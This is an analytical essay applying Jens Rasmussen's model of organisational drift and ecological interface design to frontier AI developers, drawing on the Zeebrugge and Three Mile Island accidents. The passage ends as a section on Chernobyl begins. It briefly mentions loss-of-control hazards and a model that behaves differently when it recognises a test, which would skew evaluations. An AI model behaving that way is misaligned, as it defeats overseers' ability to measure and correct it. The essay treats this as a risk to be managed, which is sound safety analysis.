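# Making the boundary of unacceptable AI risk visible to developers

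## Why organisations drift toward a safety boundary they cannot see

Every hazardous activity has a boundary of safe operation, known or unknown, beyond which the people in charge may lose control of the hazard. Safety researchers have long asked why competent organisations cross it despite having rules and protective equipment. Jens Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk for several decades at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, gave an influential answer in *Risk management in a dynamic society* (1997). He argued that organisations under competitive pressure tend to migrate toward accidents through ordinary, locally sensible decisions. He thought the people making these decisions should be able to see the boundary they are approaching. His advice may now apply to artificial intelligence, where a few companies compete to build systems that could cause very serious harm.

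Rasmussen objected to the habit of blaming accidents on individuals. Accident reviews often name human error as a determining factor in 70 to 80% of cases. He thought this figure explained little, because people at work almost never follow instructions to the letter. Civil servants can disrupt work without going on strike by following every rule exactly, and even nuclear plant operators adapt their written procedures to their workload. So after an accident, an investigator can nearly always find someone who broke a formal rule, often by doing what everyone in that job did. Rasmussen argued that if that person had acted differently, some other small variation would very likely have triggered the accident later. He wanted a model of what shapes people's behaviour during normal work.

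### The migration model

Rasmussen pictured an organisation's work as something that moves around inside a space of possible ways of doing the job. Three boundaries enclose the space:

- **Economic failure.** Beyond this line the work costs more than the organisation can afford.
- **Unacceptable workload.** Beyond this line the job demands more effort than the staff can or will give.
- **Functionally acceptable performance.** Beyond this line the work no longer keeps the hazard under control. This is the boundary of safe operation.

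Inside the space, targets and rules leave people a lot of freedom. They decide as they work what order to do the steps in, how long to spend on a check and which of two urgent jobs comes first.

Two steady pressures, which Rasmussen called gradients, act on those choices. Managers push for efficiency, which moves the work away from economic failure. Staff look for the easiest way to get through the day, which moves it away from unacceptable workload. Together, these pressures push the work toward the safety boundary, because neither pushes it away from there.

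Organisations move toward the boundary through small local experiments. Conditions change from day to day and people vary their methods to suit, which reminded Rasmussen of the Brownian motion of molecules in a gas. The gradients give this variation a direction by influencing which changes last. Suppose a maintenance crew has a twenty-minute check to do, and on a busy night someone does it in five. Nothing goes wrong, and everybody can see the time saved. The five-minute check becomes normal, and the next shortcut starts from there. The result is a systematic migration toward the boundary, although nobody has decided to accept more risk. Rasmussen added that if the crossing is irreversible, an error or an accident may follow.

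Rasmussen's diagram also shows a perceived boundary, which is where the people doing the work believe the limit to be. They steer by this line, which lies some way inside the real boundary. Rasmussen labelled the gap between the two the error margin. *Transgressing the boundaries*, a Surfing Complexity blog post about the diagram, explains that it has two lines because nobody knows exactly where the real boundary is.

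Unlike a safety margin, which somebody deliberately chooses to keep, the error margin between the perceived boundary and the real one can shrink without anyone deciding to reduce it. A long run without accidents may persuade people that the limit lies further out than they thought. The real boundary can also move inward, for instance because new equipment behaves differently. Rasmussen drew the perceived boundary on the safe side of the real one, but his model doesn't require it to stay there. If it lies on the far side, people will cross the real boundary while believing that they still have room.

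Rasmussen based this account on court reports from several disasters, including the chemical plant accidents at Bhopal and Flixborough, the Chernobyl nuclear accident and the capsizing of a ferry at Zeebrugge. In his reading, each followed a systematic migration under pressure to cut costs, rather than a coincidence of independent failures. But these cases had court reports because they ended badly. They make it plausible that migration can precede a disaster, but they don't show how often organisations under the same pressure migrate, or how many of those stop in time.

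Rasmussen's model is also qualitative. Its axes have no units, so nobody can use it to calculate how far a company is from the boundary. *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen* (Krasnovsky, 2026) describes two obstacles to turning the model into a monitoring tool for software systems. Many of the useful signals, such as effort or remaining margin, are shares of a whole, and standard methods for spotting anomalies can then mistake a safe trade-off for accumulating risk. The software's structure also changes so often that a monitoring scheme can be out of date before a rare boundary event occurs. It seems best to treat the model as an account of a mechanism and to be cautious about using it to predict.

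Researchers also disagree somewhat about the shape of the space. David Woods, a safety researcher with a background in aviation, thinks of a system as having an envelope with several edges, any of which can produce an accident. Surfing Complexity contrasts this with Rasmussen's model, in which only the safety boundary matters for accidents, because the pressures push people away from the other two boundaries and they rarely reach them. Woods also thinks pressure to be faster and cheaper makes a system brittle, so it copes badly near its edges. If Woods is right, an organisation that watches one limit carefully may still be close to another.

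### How layered defences hide the boundary

In simple settings, people often notice when they come near a dangerous limit. Rasmussen's earlier paper *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management* gives the example of driving through Paris in the rush hour, which people survive because their slips have immediate effects that they can correct. In large industrial systems, a precaution usually prevents slips from having such effects.

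Engineers protect hazardous plants through defence in depth, which means using several independent barriers, alarms and backup systems so that no single fault or mistake can cause a disaster. This arrangement can hide faults. When a worker disables one barrier, or a backup pump fails while idle, the other defences still hold and production continues as before. The fault stays in the system as what Rasmussen called a latent error. He even spoke of the "fallacy" of defence in depth, meaning that the method fails unless management takes special care to find and repair hidden faults.

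Suppose a system has three barriers that fail independently, and each is out of order 1% of the time. All three will be out together one millionth of the time (0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01). If faults occur just as often but take ten times as long to find, each barrier will be out 10% of the time, and all three will be out together one thousandth of the time, a thousandfold increase. This is why Rasmussen expected more benefit from shortening the time that latent errors persist than from making them rarer.

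Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it assumes that the barriers fail independently. A company that needs to save money will probably save it on several barriers at once, so maintenance slips, training gets shorter and staffing gets thinner in the same years. Rasmussen concluded that where pressure for cost-effectiveness dominates, layered defences are likely to degenerate systematically over time. After an accident, investigators often find that the conditions for it were in place well before the event that triggered it.

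Layered defences also make each person's safety boundary depend on what others have done. A mechanic who skips an inspection is still well within safe limits if every other barrier works, but the same omission may be enough to cause an accident if two other departments have already let their own barriers lapse. Both situations look the same to the mechanic, and no one at the working level has the information to locate the boundary.

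Rasmussen argued that a separate risk management programme will be an early victim when an organisation adapts to economic pressure, because its success produces no visible results. Meanwhile, smooth production looks like evidence of safety. In 1986 the Atomic Industrial Forum, a nuclear industry body, proposed plant availability as an indirect index of safety, on the grounds that poor availability usually accompanies defective equipment or operations. Rasmussen accepted that high availability was necessary for safety but denied that it was sufficient, since a plant can run without interruption while its unused defences decay.

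### The capsizing at Zeebrugge

On 6 March 1987 the car ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* flooded and capsized just outside the Belgian port of Zeebrugge. The British government's accident page, *Flooding and capsize of ro-ro passenger ferry Herald of Free Enterprise* (2015), gives the death toll as 193; the official report of September 1987 had confirmed 188. The ship had sailed with its bow doors open. The crewman who should have closed them was asleep in his cabin, and the captain, who could not see the doors from the bridge, assumed they were shut.

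Rasmussen attributed the accident to more than two men's mistakes. He drew a tree of causes that spans six areas of work: vessel design, harbour design, cargo management, passenger management, traffic scheduling and the operation of the ship. Some branches concern stability. A shipyard had added equipment that made the ship heavier, truck companies routinely carried excess loads, and passenger numbers were too high. Others concern the way the ship docked and left. Managers had transferred the *Herald* to Zeebrugge, where the berth differed from the one at Calais. The ramp could not reach the upper vehicle deck, so the crew had to take on ballast water to lower the bow, and the ship left port with its bow still low. The tree also includes the company's standing orders, time pressure, the crew's working patterns and what Rasmussen called unsafe heuristics, meaning rules of thumb that usually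 worked.

A passenger manager who let too many people aboard used up some of the ship's reserve of stability, but the ship sailed normally. The scheduler who moved the *Herald* to a different route had a timetable to fill. Open doors did not reliably produce a warning, since ships of the same company had put to sea with doors open before and had come to no harm. Each decision reduced the safety margin that the others relied on. An analyst could lay out the combination quite easily after the capsizing, but beforehand decision makers in separate departments very likely would "not see the wood for the trees", as Rasmussen put it.

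The official investigation, under Mr Justice Sheen, was less forgiving. It found plain carelessness on board and among the company's managers ashore, and a tree of causes can make such negligence look inevitable. I think the two accounts don't conflict, because they answer different questions. Sheen had to establish who had failed in a duty, while Rasmussen wanted to know whether punishing or replacing those people would have prevented the next accident. The tree suggests that most of the conditions for it would have remained.

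Outside supervision did not reliably correct the drift in shipping, because the supervisors were under pressure too. Rasmussen used studies of supertanker and ferry accidents to map conflicts among the organisations meant to keep ships safe. In the depressed shipping market of the 1980s, competition neutralised the influence of insurers and national administrations, while shipowners influenced the classification societies that set and check technical standards. Regulation also lagged, because technology changes faster than management structures, and law changes more slowly still. Regulators typically needed six to ten years to write adequate detailed rules.

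### Rasmussen's remedy

Correcting individual deviations from a planned procedure will not help much if the trouble lies in the forces that shape everyday work. Rasmussen considered several alternatives. An organisation can widen the margin between normal operation and loss of control, but people tend to adapt and use up the extra room. It can also run campaigns to make staff more aware of the danger. He thought such campaigns could counter the constant pressure for efficiency, but only for as long as someone keeps them going.

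Rasmussen preferred an approach in which the organisation makes an "explicit identification of the boundaries of safe operation" and makes efforts "to make these boundaries visible to the actors", the people whose decisions bring the work closer to the limit. It also gives those people "an opportunity to learn to cope with the boundaries". He wrote that this "appears to be" the most promising general approach, which leaves room for other measures alongside it.

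Rasmussen also expected an economic benefit. A company that does not know where the limit lies has to keep a large margin everywhere, and people under pressure first erode large margins that have no visible purpose, in ways that are hard to predict. Operating close to a known boundary may therefore be cheaper and safer. In the earlier paper, Rasmussen asked that decision makers be able to see their current margin to the accepted level of risk, because managers cannot reread a plant's safety report every time they make a decision.

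All of this depends on someone being able to find the boundary. By 1997, engineers could use predictive risk analysis to work out the conditions for safe operation of tightly coupled installations such as power plants. Rasmussen described doing the same for less structured work that year as still a matter for research. The problem remained in 2000, when *Proactive Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (Rasmussen and Svedung) listed how to identify and communicate the boundaries of safe operation among the field's key problems.

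### The AI companies and their hazards

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are examples. Training adjusts a model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how it responds, and developers often cannot tell in advance exactly which abilities will result. Three kinds of decision can bring such a company closer to a boundary:

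- **Training:** whether to start or continue a run that may produce a model with new and dangerous abilities.
- **Internal use:** whether to let staff put a new model to work inside the company, for example to write code or run experiments, before anyone outside has access.
- **Release:** whether to offer the model to customers, or to publish its weights, which the company cannot afterwards recall.

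Developers are most concerned about a few kinds of hazard. Someone might use a model to help make a biological weapon or attack computer systems. The important quantity here is uplift, which is how much the model increases a person's ability to cause harm. Another hazard is automated AI research, in which models do so much of the work of building their successors that capabilities advance faster than people can assess them. There is also loss of control, in which an AI system acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it and they can no longer correct or stop it.

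These hazards arise at different stages. Outsiders can misuse a model only if they get access to it, either through release or by stealing the weights. Automated research and loss of control could become dangerous during internal use, before any release. A company that examines its models closely only just before release could miss these two hazards.

Developers use capability evaluations, which test what a model can do, to try to judge how close they are to the boundary of unacceptable risk. An evaluator might ask a model to troubleshoot a laboratory procedure, or to break into a computer network built for the test. These tests measure ability, but the risk also depends on who can use the model and on the safeguards around it, such as misuse filters, access limits and protection of the weights.

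A safety framework is a developer's published policy on how it assesses and limits severe risks from its models. In Rasmussen's terms, any limits it contains mark a perceived boundary, and the company uses evaluations to measure its distance from that boundary. Rasmussen held that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel", which applies to a safety framework as much as to a chemical plant. Layered safeguards can also hide their own deterioration, as they do in other fields. If a misuse filter stops working while access limits still keep attackers out, the company may see no harm and have no reason to check the filter.

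## What makes a boundary visible: lessons from control-room displays

A boundary of safe operation is visible to decision makers if the information they routinely use shows how far they are from it, in terms they can act on and early enough to do so. An organisation can know where the boundary lies, and have every instrument needed to locate it, while its operators still cannot see it.

Under this definition, a limit in a policy document is not visible to someone who makes decisions without opening the document. Neither is a limit whose distance people have to work out by combining several readings in their heads. Rasmussen asked that people receive their objectives in a form that matches the actions they can take, and that they be able to compare those objectives with readings of the actual state.

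The time available depends on speed as well as distance. A gap of thirty metres is ample at walking pace but far too short at motorway speed. The psychologist James Gibson, whose ideas inspired much of the research on displays, described drivers as steering through a "field of safe travel". *Ecological Interface Design for Vehicle Locomotion Control* (van Paassen, Borst and colleagues, 2018) reproduces a version of the diagram of this field, with the car's minimum stopping distance marked inside it.

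### The missing reading at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania lost cooling water for more than two hours, and part of its core melted. Meanwhile, the operators watched a gauge that seemed to show plenty of water.

The water in such a reactor is at 500 to 600 degrees Fahrenheit and stays liquid only because it is under high pressure. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, keeps the pressure steady. According to Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *an extremely small malfunction and then something terrible happened* (1979), operators learned to keep watching the water level in this tank. If it was high enough, they assumed the reactor had enough water.

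That morning a relief valve stuck open and water began to escape. btw.media's *three mile island control room instrumentation accountability* describes two misleading instruments. One was a panel light that showed that the control system had sent the valve a command to close, but not whether the valve had closed. The other showed the water level rising in the pressurizer, because steam forming elsewhere in the system was pushing water into the tank. The operators' training had stressed not letting the pressurizer fill completely, so they cut back the emergency water supply. The leak continued for about two hours and twenty-two minutes, until they closed a second valve.

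The operators needed to know how close the water was to boiling, which depends on pressure and temperature together:

margin to boiling = boiling point at the current pressure − actual temperature

Suppose the water is at 580°F. At a pressure of 2,200 pounds per square inch, it would boil at about 650°F, so the margin is 70 degrees. If the pressure falls to 1,300 pounds per square inch, the boiling point drops to about 577°F and the water starts turning to steam, but the temperature gauge still reads 580°F.

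The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that the control room showed pressure and temperature, but no instrument directly indicated that the combination meant the water was turning into steam. More than 100 alarms went off in the first few minutes, and operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The operators knew in general terms that water under pressure can reach its boiling point, but the Commission found that they had never had specific training about the dangers of this happening in the core. It also found that Burns and Roe, the plant's architect-engineer, had never systematically evaluated how well the control room would serve in a serious accident.

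More than a year before the accident, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, another power producer, had already analysed what might happen if the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell. The reactor's manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, took nine months to respond to the analysis and never told its customers about the concern. The company had identified a similar problem itself after an incident at another plant. Some experts therefore understood this part of the boundary well enough to describe it, but the people who were about to cross it still couldn't see it.

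The President's Commission recommended clear computer displays of the key measurements for accident conditions, and instruments that show the actual position of valves. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gave plants until January 1980 to provide a schedule for installing a subcooling meter, which shows the margin to boiling. Plants had another year to install any further instruments they proposed. In a letter, *Instrumentation for Detection of Inadequate Core Cooling* (1980), the operator of a plant in Arkansas told the NRC that the plant's existing instruments could detect inadequate core cooling and that it did not plan to add any.

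The subcooling meter was an improvement, but a later NRC discussion raised a weakness. Its reading doesn't show why the margin has fallen to zero. The cause may be a water leak, which may end with the core uncovered, or overcooling, from which the plant can recover without the core ever being in danger. *Post-implementation review of inadequate core cooling instrumentation* describes a stricter requirement that instruments indicate unambiguously both when the core is approaching inadequate cooling and when it has reached it. Plants also had to consider measuring the water level in the reactor itself. Engineers understood the physics completely, but they still needed more than one attempt to display the right quantity.

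### Displays that show how the system works

Rasmussen and the engineer Kim Vicente developed a general method for designing better displays, called ecological interface design. The word "ecological" comes from Gibson's study of how animals perceive what their surroundings allow them to do. In *Coping with human errors through system design*, Rasmussen and Vicente (1989) argued that training and good design cannot remove human error entirely, because many errors come from the same adaptive processes by which people learn. They wanted displays to help people notice the effects of an error and recover from it.

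Their method relies on a distinction between three ways of controlling one's actions:

- **Skill-based behaviour** is practised action guided by continuous perception, such as keeping a car in its lane.
- **Rule-based behaviour** means recognising a familiar sign and applying a learned response, such as braking at a red light.
- **Knowledge-based behaviour** means reasoning from an understanding of how the system works, because no learned response fits.

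The operators at Three Mile Island saw a high water level and followed a rule to reduce the flow, which would usually have been right. To discover that the rule no longer applied, they would have had to reason about pressure, temperature and steam while a hundred alarms were sounding. *Ecological interface design* (Vicente and Rasmussen, 1992) sets two goals for a display. It should support skill-based, rule-based and knowledge-based behaviour, and it should not make people think harder than the task requires.

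Conventional control rooms did poorly on the second goal because they typically gave each sensor its own dial and left operators to work out the relationships. Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, asked readers to imagine tying a shoe by typing commands to two robot arms and reading fifteen meters that gave the separate coordinates of each lace, each arm and the shoe. All the data would be there, but a snapped lace would be very hard to notice.

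A designer decides what a display should contain by describing the system at several levels, which together form an abstraction hierarchy. Each level gives the reasons for what is in the level below and the means of achieving what is in the level above. The 1990 paper works through the example of DURESS, a computer simulation in which an operator supplies two tanks with heated water.

| Level | What it describes | In DURESS |
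|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Keep the tanks at 40°C and 20°C and meet the demand for water |
| Abstract function | The laws that govern it | Conservation of mass and energy |
| Generalised function | The processes that achieve this | Supplying, storing, heating and removing water |
| Physical function | The parts and their settings | Six valves, two pumps and two heaters |
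| Physical form | Layout and appearance | Where the parts are and how the pipes connect them |

A conventional diagram of DURESS shows the purposes and the equipment but leaves out the middle levels. The ecological display includes them by drawing equations as shapes. For example, the volume of water in a tank changes at a rate equal to the inflow minus the outflow, divided by the density of water. The display shows this as a funnel whose top is as wide as the inflow and whose bottom is as wide as the outflow. If the bottom is wider, the operator can see at a glance that the level should be falling.

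This also helps with faults that nobody planned for. Suppose the inflow and outflow are equal, so the sides of the funnel are vertical, but the level is dropping. Some water must be escaping by a route that the instruments do not cover. The operator can work this out without a procedure for leaks, even if the designer never thought about leaks, because mass is conserved in a broken plant just as it is in a healthy one.

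Vicente and Rasmussen acknowledged that the designer chooses in advance which properties to display. If a shoelace breaks, its tension suddenly matters, but the display won't show tension unless the designer thought to include it. "You have to trust the designer," they wrote. They expected physical laws to limit this problem, because those laws and the equipment determine how operators can respond, whatever goes wrong.

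### Where ecological displays helped

Several experiments have compared ecological displays with conventional ones. *Ecological Interface Design and Fault Management Performance* reports a six-month study using a later version of DURESS. One group worked with an ecological display and another with a traditional diagram of pipes and instruments. Both groups started up, adjusted and shut down the process and dealt with routine and unusual faults, and at the end they swapped displays. Performance varied a lot between individuals, but overall, people using the ecological display detected faults faster, diagnosed them more accurately and compensated for them sooner. The length of the study makes it less likely that the display only helped beginners.

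A display that combines many readings might be more vulnerable to bad data. *Ecological interface design and sensor noise* (St-Cyr, Jamieson and Vicente, 2013) tested this by gradually adding noise to some of the sensors in another version of DURESS. Participants with the ecological display still reached their targets significantly faster at every level of noise. This is reassuring about noisy readings, but it doesn't address precise readings of the wrong quantity, like the pressurizer level.

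The most realistic test took place in Norway, at a full simulator of a 1,200-megawatt nuclear plant. Lau, Jamieson and colleagues (2008), in *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design*, recruited six licensed crews from the plant that the simulator copies. They compared three sets of displays: computer versions of the plant's original panels, improved versions with some added graphics and trend lines, and ecological displays. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one operator in each crew.

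After about seven hours of training, each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. The researchers divided each scenario into a detection phase, the five to ten minutes before the first alarm, and a mitigation phase, the 30 to 40 minutes after it. An expert watched the operators and scored them from 0 to 3 on each action in a list that specialists had chosen beforehand.

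The ecological displays had a marked advantage only in detecting problems that the procedures did not cover. Differences in the other three combinations were negligible. The researchers had also expected an advantage in dealing with these unfamiliar problems after the alarm, but did not find one. After adjustment for workload, the interaction between display, scenario and phase was statistically significant (p = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

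Catherine Burns, a member of the same team, led a separate report on the operators' situation awareness, meaning their grasp of what was happening in the plant. The researchers similarly found that ecological displays improved awareness only when operators could not rely on procedures. For procedural work, they suggested adding displays built around specific tasks.

This is quite encouraging for Rasmussen's advice, because a visible boundary should be most useful for detecting an unforeseen problem before any alarm. But the evidence is thin. The comparison involved six operators, each of whom used each type of display in only one unfamiliar scenario. The team that ran the experiment had also designed the ecological displays, and the expert who scored the operators could presumably see which displays they were using. The result also suggests that seeing a problem sooner does not necessarily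 help people fix it.

### Four questions for the person who decides

Decision makers need more than a good display. Rasmussen treated risk management as a control task, like keeping a tank at the right temperature, and regarded everyone whose decisions affect the hazard as a controller. He asked whether each controller has usable objectives, information about the actual state of affairs, and the competence and commitment to act.

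Suppose the chief executive of a frontier developer must decide this week whether to release a new model, and a rival released a similar one last month. The sales team has given the executive a launch date and a revenue target, which are specific enough to act on. The safety objective may be to avoid contributing to a catastrophe, which is too general for the executive to decide from. Rasmussen noted that objectives start out general and that people have to interpret them for their own situation. If nobody has done this for safety before launch week, the executive will have to do it under pressure.

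Information about the actual state also has to be comparable with the objective. The executive might learn that the model solved 60% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems, while the objective concerns the chance that someone uses the model to cause mass harm. Specialists have to connect the two with a written argument, as Anthropic does in its Risk Reports, and the executive has to judge whether the argument holds. The Zeebrugge case suggests that the executive also needs to see gaps in different departments together, such as a postponed security upgrade and a misuse filter that does not yet work in every language.

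For Rasmussen, competence includes knowing how the system responds to one's actions, and much of this knowledge comes from practice. An executive who has launched ten products probably knows well how customers react to a price or a delay. But the executive has no comparable experience of how much safer a release becomes if the company allows only vetted customers to use it, because none of the ten launches led to a catastrophe. Expert staff can help, but they lack that experience too.

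Rasmussen asked two things about commitment, whether decision makers have the right priorities (for instance, whether they will pay to maintain defences) and whether anything in the flow of their work prompts them to think about risk. A display can help with the second. If the state of the safeguards appears on the same page as the launch date, the executive will at least have to look at it. But no display will make someone give up revenue, and an executive who sees the boundary clearly may still decide to go closer. By contrast, the operators at Three Mile Island had every reason to want to protect the reactor, so better instruments might well have been enough for them.

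### What could take the place of physical laws

The success of ecological displays may not carry over to AI, because it comes mostly from systems that obey known physical laws. *Ecological Interface Design* (Bennett and Flach, 2019) reviewed three decades of research and found that the method had been "remarkably successful" for work on such systems, such as running an industrial process. Researchers had largely ignored work that depends on people's intentions, such as searching for information. The risk from an AI model depends heavily on its users' intentions, since the same answer about a virus can help a vaccine researcher or an attacker.

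Vicente and Rasmussen's 1990 paper lists three kinds of constraint that a display can show: the purposes of the system, the laws that govern it and the conditions that its designers built in. A developer could describe the purposes of an AI release and its built-in conditions, such as who has access and which filters are running. The laws, which belong on the second row of the hierarchy, are harder to describe.

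For some hazards, a developer can fill in that row. Suppose a model's weights take up one terabyte and the company limits all traffic leaving the servers that hold them to one megabyte per second. A thief would need more than eleven days to copy the weights over that network, although compression might shorten this. The company could also compare the data leaving the servers with the amount that customers' requests account for, much as DURESS compares the water entering and leaving a tank. An unexplained difference would be a reason to investigate, even if nobody had foreseen the method of theft.

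Uplift has no equivalent. Scaling laws relate the computing power used in training to a model's average error in predicting text, but they are patterns fitted to past models, and developers cannot tell from a lower average error whether a model can help someone make a weapon. No known law connects a score on a laboratory test with the harm that would follow from release. A designer could draw a dial for uplift, but its scale would rest on expert judgement.

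Such a dial could be worse than none if people trusted it as they would a thermometer. The level in the pressurizer was a good guide to the amount of water in the reactor during normal operation, but not after the water began to boil. An evaluation score might likewise track danger well in today's models but not in a more capable one, for example if that model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

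Designers have extended the method to automated machines. Van Paassen and colleagues describe work on unmanned vehicles in which the operator's display changes with the degree of automation. As the vehicle takes over more of the steering, the operator needs less detail about immediate movements and more about longer-term matters, such as the resources left for the mission. A similar principle may suit an AI company, where an engineer watching a training run and an executive planning a release work on very different timescales. But the vehicles move according to known physics, so this research does not show how to display abilities that a system's makers cannot fully predict.

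Some lessons from the control room don't depend on knowing the laws that govern a system. The valve light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the valve instead of the valve's position, and a developer can make the same mistake by recording only that a misuse filter is switched on. It would be more informative to send the filter a sample of known attacks every day and show the executive what share it blocked. If the share falls from 98% to 70% after a software update, the company can see that the safeguard has weakened, even though nobody can calculate how much closer this brings it to a catastrophe.

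## Visible boundaries compared with additional rules

Organisations often write another rule after an accident. Rasmussen thought top-down rules could work in a stable society, where planners can analyse each task in advance. He considered them inadequate where technology and markets change quickly, and preferred to show people the boundary of safe operation.

These approaches overlap, because a written rule can also state a boundary. "Open the valve, then start the pump" prescribes a sequence of actions, while "Keep the pressure below 70 bar" sets a limit and lets the operator decide how to stay within it. Rasmussen objected to controlling people through prescribed sequences and fighting every departure from them.

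### The case against prescribing each step

People who write instructions often think about one task at a time, while the people who follow them have several in progress. An engineer at an AI company might have one procedure for investigating a suspicious customer and another for restoring a failed server, but neither covers what to do when both happen at once. The author could consult the staff and add instructions for such combinations, but ten tasks form 45 pairs, not counting larger combinations, and a longer rule book is harder to use under pressure.

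Work also involves choices that no instruction settles. Rasmussen pointed out that anyone who writes out a complete sequence of steps has to fill the gaps with whatever seems rational to an instructor. Engineers can remove some of this freedom, for instance with a lock that stops a machine from starting while its guard is open. Rasmussen accepted that step-by-step analysis is useful where a technical system controls behaviour very tightly, but the decision to release an AI model is much less constrained. The rule "test every new model before release" does not specify how many days the testers get, or whether a modest update counts as a new model.

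These gaps help explain Rasmussen's observation that people almost never follow instructions to the letter. A manager might see this as a reason to enforce the rules better. Boskeljon-Horst, De Boer and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Conflicts, Classical Management and Constructivism*, offer some evidence on both positions. They interviewed twelve members of a Dutch air force squadron and collected 33 situations in which safety, productivity, skill-building and compliance conflicted. The standard way of working complied with the rules in 30 of them, which suggests that Rasmussen's claim was too strong, but the squadron did not achieve its goals in any of those 30.

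In 22 of the situations, staff had invented an informal routine, and 20 of these routines achieved the goals. Some stayed within the rules. For example, requests for training terrain took at least two weeks of paperwork, so staff put everything the authorities needed on a single page. Twelve routines broke a rule, and three of those slightly increased the safety risk while two reduced it. The researchers had picked this squadron because it seemed good at improvising, so other units may improvise less. More worryingly, they found no evidence that anyone had tested the routines for new risks, and the squadron hid several of them from the rest of the organisation. Strict enforcement might well lead staff to hide more of them.

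Rasmussen's remaining premise is that detailed rules take years to write and so lag behind the technology. Laws with few technical instructions can be written much faster, largely because they leave those instructions to the companies. California passed one such AI safety law, SB 53, in 2025, only a year after the governor vetoed a more demanding bill. Rasmussen described a similar solution in American workplace law, where the "general duty clause" requires every employer to provide a workplace free from recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious harm, and leaves the employer to work out how.

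He inferred that an organisation should control how people behave near the boundary and stop trying to correct every deviation from a planned path. His premises show only that detailed instructions are not enough to keep complex work safe. It doesn't follow that a visible boundary is enough, or that an organisation could do without the instructions.

### Beginners, inspectors and people who want to cross

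*Working to rule or working safely?* (Hale and Borys, 2013) reviews research since 1986 on workplace safety rules and describes two opposing views of them. In the classical view, experts write rules in advance as fixed limits on people's freedom, and managers should suppress violations. In the constructivist view, rules are local and changing, workers are the real experts, and competence is largely the ability to adapt rules to circumstances. Rasmussen's account of everyday work fits the constructivist view better.

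A weakness of the classical view is that an organisation can deal with exceptions only by adding to the rule book. Hale and Borys also identified two groups that the constructivist view serves badly. Beginners don't yet have the experience to work out what to do from a general aim, so they need someone else's rules for a time. Inspectors need written rules to check against, and they cannot easily see practices that workers have developed among themselves.

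Both problems arise in AI. A company that trains its first frontier model is a beginner even if its engineers are excellent, and nobody has long experience of managing these hazards. An inspector can confirm in a day that the company tested its misuse filter each morning, but judging a two-hundred-page argument that the model is safe takes much longer, and the inspector may have to rely on the company's own specialists.

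Hale and Borys proposed combining the two views. The people who follow the rules would help write them, and would regularly and explicitly discuss with their supervisors which rules still fit the work. Supervisors would pass problems on to technical, safety and legal experts. The proposal would keep written rules for beginners and inspectors, and would make the informal routines of a squadron like the Dutch one visible. Hale and Borys offered it for field testing, so their review does not show that it reduces accidents.

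An executive who sees the boundary may still choose to cross it, so somebody outside the company may need the power to enforce it. Rasmussen reported public concern that broad legal duties are too loose and hard to enforce because they leave so much to the companies. Governments had typically responded by requiring companies to document how they were meeting the duty and to disclose this to the regulator, local officials and the people at risk.

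### Whether people move closer to a limit they can see

A safety measure can fail because people respond to it by taking more risk, a behaviour researchers call risk compensation. A strong version, risk homeostasis, holds that people adjust their behaviour until the risk they perceive returns to its old level. If so, seeing the boundary clearly might mainly lead people to work closer to it.

Much of the evidence comes from studies of anti-lock brakes, which keep a car's wheels from locking in an emergency stop so that the driver can still steer. In a German experiment, researchers randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with or without anti-lock brakes, so that cautious drivers could not choose the safer cars. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* identifies six ways in which drivers compensated, including paying less attention because they felt safer and overestimating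 their safety in some conditions. In Norway, researchers filmed 213 taxis on the way to Oslo airport. *An investigation of behavioural adaptation to airbags and antilock brakes* (1997) reports that taxis with anti-lock brakes followed the vehicle ahead significantly more closely. They did not drive faster, although heavy traffic may have prevented it.

But compensation does not seem to cancel the whole benefit. *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (Kahane and Dang, 2009) analysed American crashes from 1995 to 2007. Anti-lock brakes reduced the overall crash rate by 6% for cars and 8% for light trucks and vans, but had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with these brakes killed fewer pedestrians, but their fatal run-off-road crashes rose by 9%, and by 34% on wet, snowy or icy roads. Kahane and Dang had no convincing explanation for the rise. Data from the early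 1990s had shown a rise of 28%. Some of the harm may have come from inexperience, because many drivers at that time did not know how to use the brakes, and public campaigns only later taught them to keep pressing the pedal. Results for other safety equipment also vary. *Are car safety systems associated with more speeding violations?* cites one study in which helmets had no effect on cyclists' speed and another in which men, but not women, rode faster with them.

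Anti-lock brakes extend the limit of control without showing the driver where it is. Rasmussen used them as evidence against relying on wider margins. They don't directly test his own remedy of making the limit visible, but that remedy would also have people working close to the limit.

Whether that is safe depends on where people were working before and how much their work varies. Suppose the limit is 80 on some scale, but a team knows only that it is between 60 and 100. A cautious team stops at 55. If it then learns that the limit is 80, it may move up to 75. It will stay safe if its work varies by 2 points from day to day, but not if it varies by 10. A bolder team that had unknowingly drifted past the limit to 90 would have reason to move back. An organisation that reveals a boundary should therefore also set a safety margin larger than the normal variation and explain what the margin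 is for.

Rasmussen added that safety near the limit depends on the chance of recovery. A measure advertised as an improvement can do harm if it narrows the zone in which people can still recover or makes the loss of control more abrupt. A developer can quickly shut off access to a model on its own servers but cannot recall weights it has published, so it has reason to keep a larger margin before publishing them.

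### The fifteen-rod limit at Chernobyl

On 26 April 1986 a test at the Chernobyl nuclear plant in Soviet Ukraine ended in an explosion that destroyed the reactor. The operators had broken a written limit, and Soviet experts at first blamed them for almost everything. An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) accepted much of this account in 1986 but revised its judgement in the IAEA's *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992).

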